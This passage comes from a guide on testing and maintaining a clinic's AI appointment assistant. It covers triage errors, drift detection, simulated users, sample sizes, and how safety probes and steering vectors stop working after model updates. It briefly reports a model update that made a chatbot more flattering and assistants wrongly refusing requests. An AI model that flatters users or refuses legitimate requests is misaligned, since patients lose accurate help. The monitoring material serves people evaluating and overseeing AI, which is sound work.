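Some evidence supports this. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, the general-purpose models did about as well as the chatbots built for survivors, and in the one by Tabassum's team, they did better than HopeChat on most measures. More recent models may also be safer at triage than ChatGPT Health was in January. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These cases were different from the ones given to ChatGPT Health, so the results don't measure progress since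 January.

A knowledgeable model is most useful for finding what the designers have missed. The clinic could ask one to list dangerous questions patients might ask an appointment desk, unusual ways of phrasing each one, and groups of patients whom ordinary advice would harm. It might well suggest the shared phone or the asthma patient who can still talk. A doctor could review such a list much faster than she could write one, but she would still need to look for gaps.

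But a model can have the relevant fact and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one response about the asthma attack, ChatGPT Health wrote that the raised carbon dioxide was "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then concluded that it didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. Medical knowledge also doesn't include whether the clinic's nurse is on duty or whether the prescribing doctor answers the phone.

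The clinic also can't rely on the model's knowledge to decide how much risk to accept. ChatGPT-5.5 made 4 errors in 50 recommendations, or 8%. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a redirection scores 0.2, then even counting the other 46 recommendations as right, answering beats redirecting only when the penalty for a missed emergency is less than 9 points, since 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.2. Most people would set the penalty far higher for a patient who can't breathe. Someone at the clinic has to choose the penalty and answer for that choice.

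A better model can make supervision harder. When 60% of answers are right, the rater has to catch 40% of the errors for redirecting to score higher than answering. At 80%, redirecting is still the better choice, but the rater has to catch 80% of the errors, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtler. In the example, answering becomes the better policy only above 84%. An office manager can't tell whether her assistant is above or below that threshold, so she still needs a doctor to mark a sample of its answers.

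## Testing whether the steering works

The clinic's detector, redirections and handovers can each do well in separate tests while the whole system still fails a third of the people who need it. Suppose the detector catches 90% of drift, 80% of the redirections that follow are suitable, and 90% of those lead the patient to help. If the steps are independent, only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 65%, of patients get help. The clinic therefore has to test whole conversations:

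1. Record the exact model, system prompt, thresholds and fallback replies, so that staff can run the same version again.
2. Write down the lowest acceptable result for each measure before seeing any results.
3. Gather conversations that cross each boundary (scope, competence and register), some early and some late, plus ordinary conversations of similar length.
4. Run each one several times with the steering on, and again with it off.
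5. Have staff label the transcripts without knowing which version produced them, and have a clinician mark anything medical.
6. Try the versions that pass on a small share of real patients.

The runs without steering matter because many conversations return to familiar ground on their own. If a patient asks about a recipe and then writes "So is Friday still OK?", any steering would appear to have worked.

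Repeated runs matter because one good result may be luck. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 voice assistants through 213 customer service and workplace scenarios several times each. The median gap in accuracy between a system's best performance and its reliable performance was 44 percentage points. The clinic should count a despair scenario as passed only if every run passes.

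### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what the clinic needs to know:

- **Drift caught:** of the conversations that drift, the share in which the system steps in at the first drifted message.
- **Needless interruptions:** of the conversations that stay on familiar ground, the share in which it steps in at least once.
- **Back within three turns:** of the drifted conversations that should return to appointments, the share that are on familiar ground again by the third turn after the drift began.
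- **Renewed drift:** of the conversations that came back in time, the share that drift again.
- **Task completed:** of the conversations with a booking to make, move or cancel, the share that end with the right result.
- **Referral taken up:** of the patients who needed a referral and got one, the share who reach the person or service.

The third measure leaves out patients in despair, because returning the conversation to appointments would be a failure for them. Staff also have to read a random sample of the conversations in which the system never stepped in, because they can't find the drift it missed by reading only the flagged ones.

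Even task completion is hard to judge. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks. An automatic check compared the final database with the expected one. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some tasks were faulty, and customers can't always see a wrong entry, so neither the check nor the customer's judgment is enough on its own. The clinic should check the booking and also ask the patient whether she got what she wanted.

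### Choosing between two versions

The table gives invented results for two versions of the clinic's assistant, each used in 2,000 conversations. In each set, 100 conversations drifted, of which 70 should have returned to appointments and 30 needed a referral.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Drift caught | 60 of 100 (60%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Needless interruptions | 38 of 1,900 (2%) | 190 of 1,900 (10%) |
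| Back within three turns | 35 of 70 (50%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Renewed drift | 7 of 35 (20%) | 14 of 49 (29%) |
| Task completed | 1,472 of 1,600 (92%) | 1,408 of 1,600 (88%) |
| Referral taken up | 9 of 18 (50%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |

Version B got 12 patients to help, compared with 9 for version A, and 35 of its conversations returned to familiar ground and stayed there, compared with 28. It looks worse on renewed drift and on referrals partly because it steps in more often.

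If a miss counts as 9 units of harm and a needless interruption as 1, as in the earlier example, version A totals 40 × 9 + 38 = 398 units and version B totals 15 × 9 + 190 = 325. Version B reduces drift and its total is 73 units lower, but it completes 64 fewer bookings, so version A is better if a lost booking counts as more than about 1.1 units. Staff could estimate the harm of a lost booking by phoning some of those patients. It may range from a few minutes lost, for someone who booked by phone the next morning, to something much more serious for someone who gave up on a blood test.

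That sum gives every miss the same weight. If two of the 25 extra conversations that version B caught involved despair, and missing each of those two counted as 99 units, version B's lead would grow to 253 units. Version A would then do better only if a lost booking counted as more than about 4 units.

The clinic could also use version B's sensitivity for despair and version A's for everything else. It would have to test that combination as a third version.

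### Where the conversations come from

| Method | Who writes the user's messages | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Staff, in advance | Checking that a known case still works | The user ignores what the assistant writes |
| Replayed logs | Real patients, talking to an earlier version | Testing a detector on real wording | The recorded patient can't react to a new reply |
| Simulated users | A language model, during the test | Running many full conversations cheaply | The simulated user behaves differently from a person |
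| Live trial | Real patients | Learning whether people get help | Patients meet the faults, and rare dangers may not appear |

Suppose the old assistant asked "Which day suits you?" and the patient wrote "Friday". If the new assistant instead asks "Is this about your medicines or your appointment?", the test still replays "Friday" from the log, and everything it measures after that comes from a conversation nobody would have.

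*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) avoids this by keeping the whole recorded conversation and having the model write only the last reply. But then the earlier replies are not the model's own, and *CONFETTI* (2025) warns that a model can copy the style of good recorded replies and so score better on later turns than it would unaided.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, measured how much replaying user messages from an earlier conversation can distort a test result. They used a simulated user that reacts to each reply, and picked scenarios that one model passed and another failed. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of the failures became passes. When they gave the passing model the messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of the passes became failures. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6%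 of verdicts.

Yet the overall pass rates were close, at 35.0% with replay and 36.5% with the reactive user, so an average can look believable even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Fixed scripts gave a higher rate, 43.5%, probably because they state every detail clearly. If the clinic replays version A's logs through version B, the result will depend partly on how version A behaved.

Replaying a logged conversation is valid up to the first reply that differs from the log, so it works well for testing when a detector first fires. It can't show how the patient would have responded to that new reply. This limit applies to both the replayed conversations with capping and the experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged". They state that their results exclude any later change in the user's behaviour.

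### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users do react, but they are often too easy to deal with. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, the same assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to complain less. When the team prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

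The clinic's tests need to include complaints. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with AI agents, often after the agent had taken an action. A simulator that never complains won't show how the assistant responds to a patient who writes "No, I said Friday."

The clinic can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. On tasks where GPT-4o succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of US participants. On tasks where it failed every simulated run, it succeeded with 30.8% of them. Part of that second difference is expected, because the team picked those tasks based on only five simulated runs.

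The assistant also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A good average across English speakers can therefore hide poor results for some of them.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to the clinic's case, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios, and most of the participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Simulated patients using the same models named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while real users did so in fewer than 34.5%. Simulated patients and real users also did well in different scenarios.

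In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. The models date from 2024 and the participants were not ill, so the size of the gap may differ today. Even so, testing the clinic's assistant with a simulated patient who describes every symptom would not show whether it asks about symptoms a patient leaves out.

Simulated users also make mistakes. Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12.0% of their trials, mostly because the simulated user had strayed from its instructions. If they had kept those trials, they would have blamed the assistants for some of the simulated user's errors.

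Simulated users are still useful for finding faults and comparing many versions. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the same version still performs best. The clinic could ask receptionists and volunteers to play patients, some of them in Turkish. It could then run the new detector on live messages without letting it act, to find false alarms before they interrupt anyone. In the live trial that follows, no patient should get less help in a crisis than the current assistant gives.

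### How many conversations are enough

If the clinic runs 300 independent conversations about despair and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, as with the fasting questions. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which for 1% is about 4.9%, close to the 5% that 95% confidence allows. With no failures, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations.

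At the earlier estimate of five messages a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about one bad reply every 20 days. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. One failure in 300 conversations raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the clinic fixes that failure, it needs new conversations to test with, because the fix may work only for the conversation that prompted it.

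The conversations must be independent, which is difficult to achieve. Bean and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations by repeating 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times each. In 26 of the 30, the simulated patients chose the right care in all ten runs or in none. Repeats like these add very little information about new cases. If the clinic's 300 conversations amounted to only 30 independent ones, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 9.5%.

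### After a model update

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Tessa's new feature and the GPT-4o update that made it more flattering both changed how a live chatbot behaved. An update to the model can also make a detector less reliable, even if the detector itself hasn't changed.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the clinic's 9,800 familiar turns a day, that would raise false alarms from 99 to 1,482.

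AUROC, which measures only how well a detector ranks messages, barely changed in any of these comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more of the familiar messages cross the threshold.

The clinic can easily fix this if it has kept some harmless messages. It scores 1,000 of them with the new model and sets the threshold so that ten score at or above it. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, Shire and Kim found that this brought false alarms back to about 1%. Resetting the threshold doesn't show whether the detector still catches drift, so the clinic also needs a stored set of drifted conversations.

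Some updates do damage the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes on two small open models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1–3% after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Mapping the new activations onto the old ones repaired all 111 damaged cases in the repair test without new labels. Shire and Kim found that this kind of repair often leaves the false-alarm rate wrong, so the clinic would also have to reset the threshold.

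Steering needs the same check. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built a preference for short replies into the weights of five models, then fine-tuned them on general examples. Three models kept all of the effect, one kept 29% and one lost it entirely, so the average of 73% is a poor guide to any particular model.

Moving a steering vector to a different model is riskier. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors for mathematics usually kept some of their benefit when moved within a model family. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that a vector can have the opposite effect when moved between very small models trained independently. A vector meant to make the clinic's assistant refuse could instead make it answer, so the clinic should build a new vector whenever it changes to an unrelated model.

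A clinic that rents its model may not hear about every update, so it can rerun the same stored conversations every night and compare the alarms and replies with the previous night's. Because the patients' messages are the same each time, a large difference suggests that the system has changed.

### Finding the cause of a problem

Between full tests, the first sign of trouble is often a pattern in the logs. Most patterns have more than one possible cause, so staff should check the cause before changing a threshold.

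| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated apologies in one conversation | The detector keeps firing, or the fallback reply offers no next step | Rerun the conversation with the detector off, then with a different fallback |
| Users rephrase the same request | The assistant wrongly refused, or implied that the wording was the problem | Have staff label the first version of the request and read the reply to it |
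| Sessions suddenly get shorter | People leave after a redirection, or finish their tasks faster | Compare completed bookings and phone some of those who left |
| Good scores in English alone | Staff set the thresholds, vectors or test questions in English | Measure false alarms and completed tasks separately for each language and, where possible, dialect |
| Many conversations come back, then drift again | The redirection ignored what the user needed | Read the user's next two messages |
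| Many referrals, but few people reach help | The service is closed, unsuitable or hard to contact | Call the number at the hour when patients receive it |
| Good results with simulated users, poor ones with patients | The simulator is too cooperative or gives too much information | Have people repeat some of the same tasks |
| Alarms jump overnight | The supplier changed the model, or patients are writing about something new | Rerun the stored conversations |
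| Alarms stop altogether | The detector or the link to staff has failed | Send a test message that should trigger an alarm and confirm that a nurse receives it |
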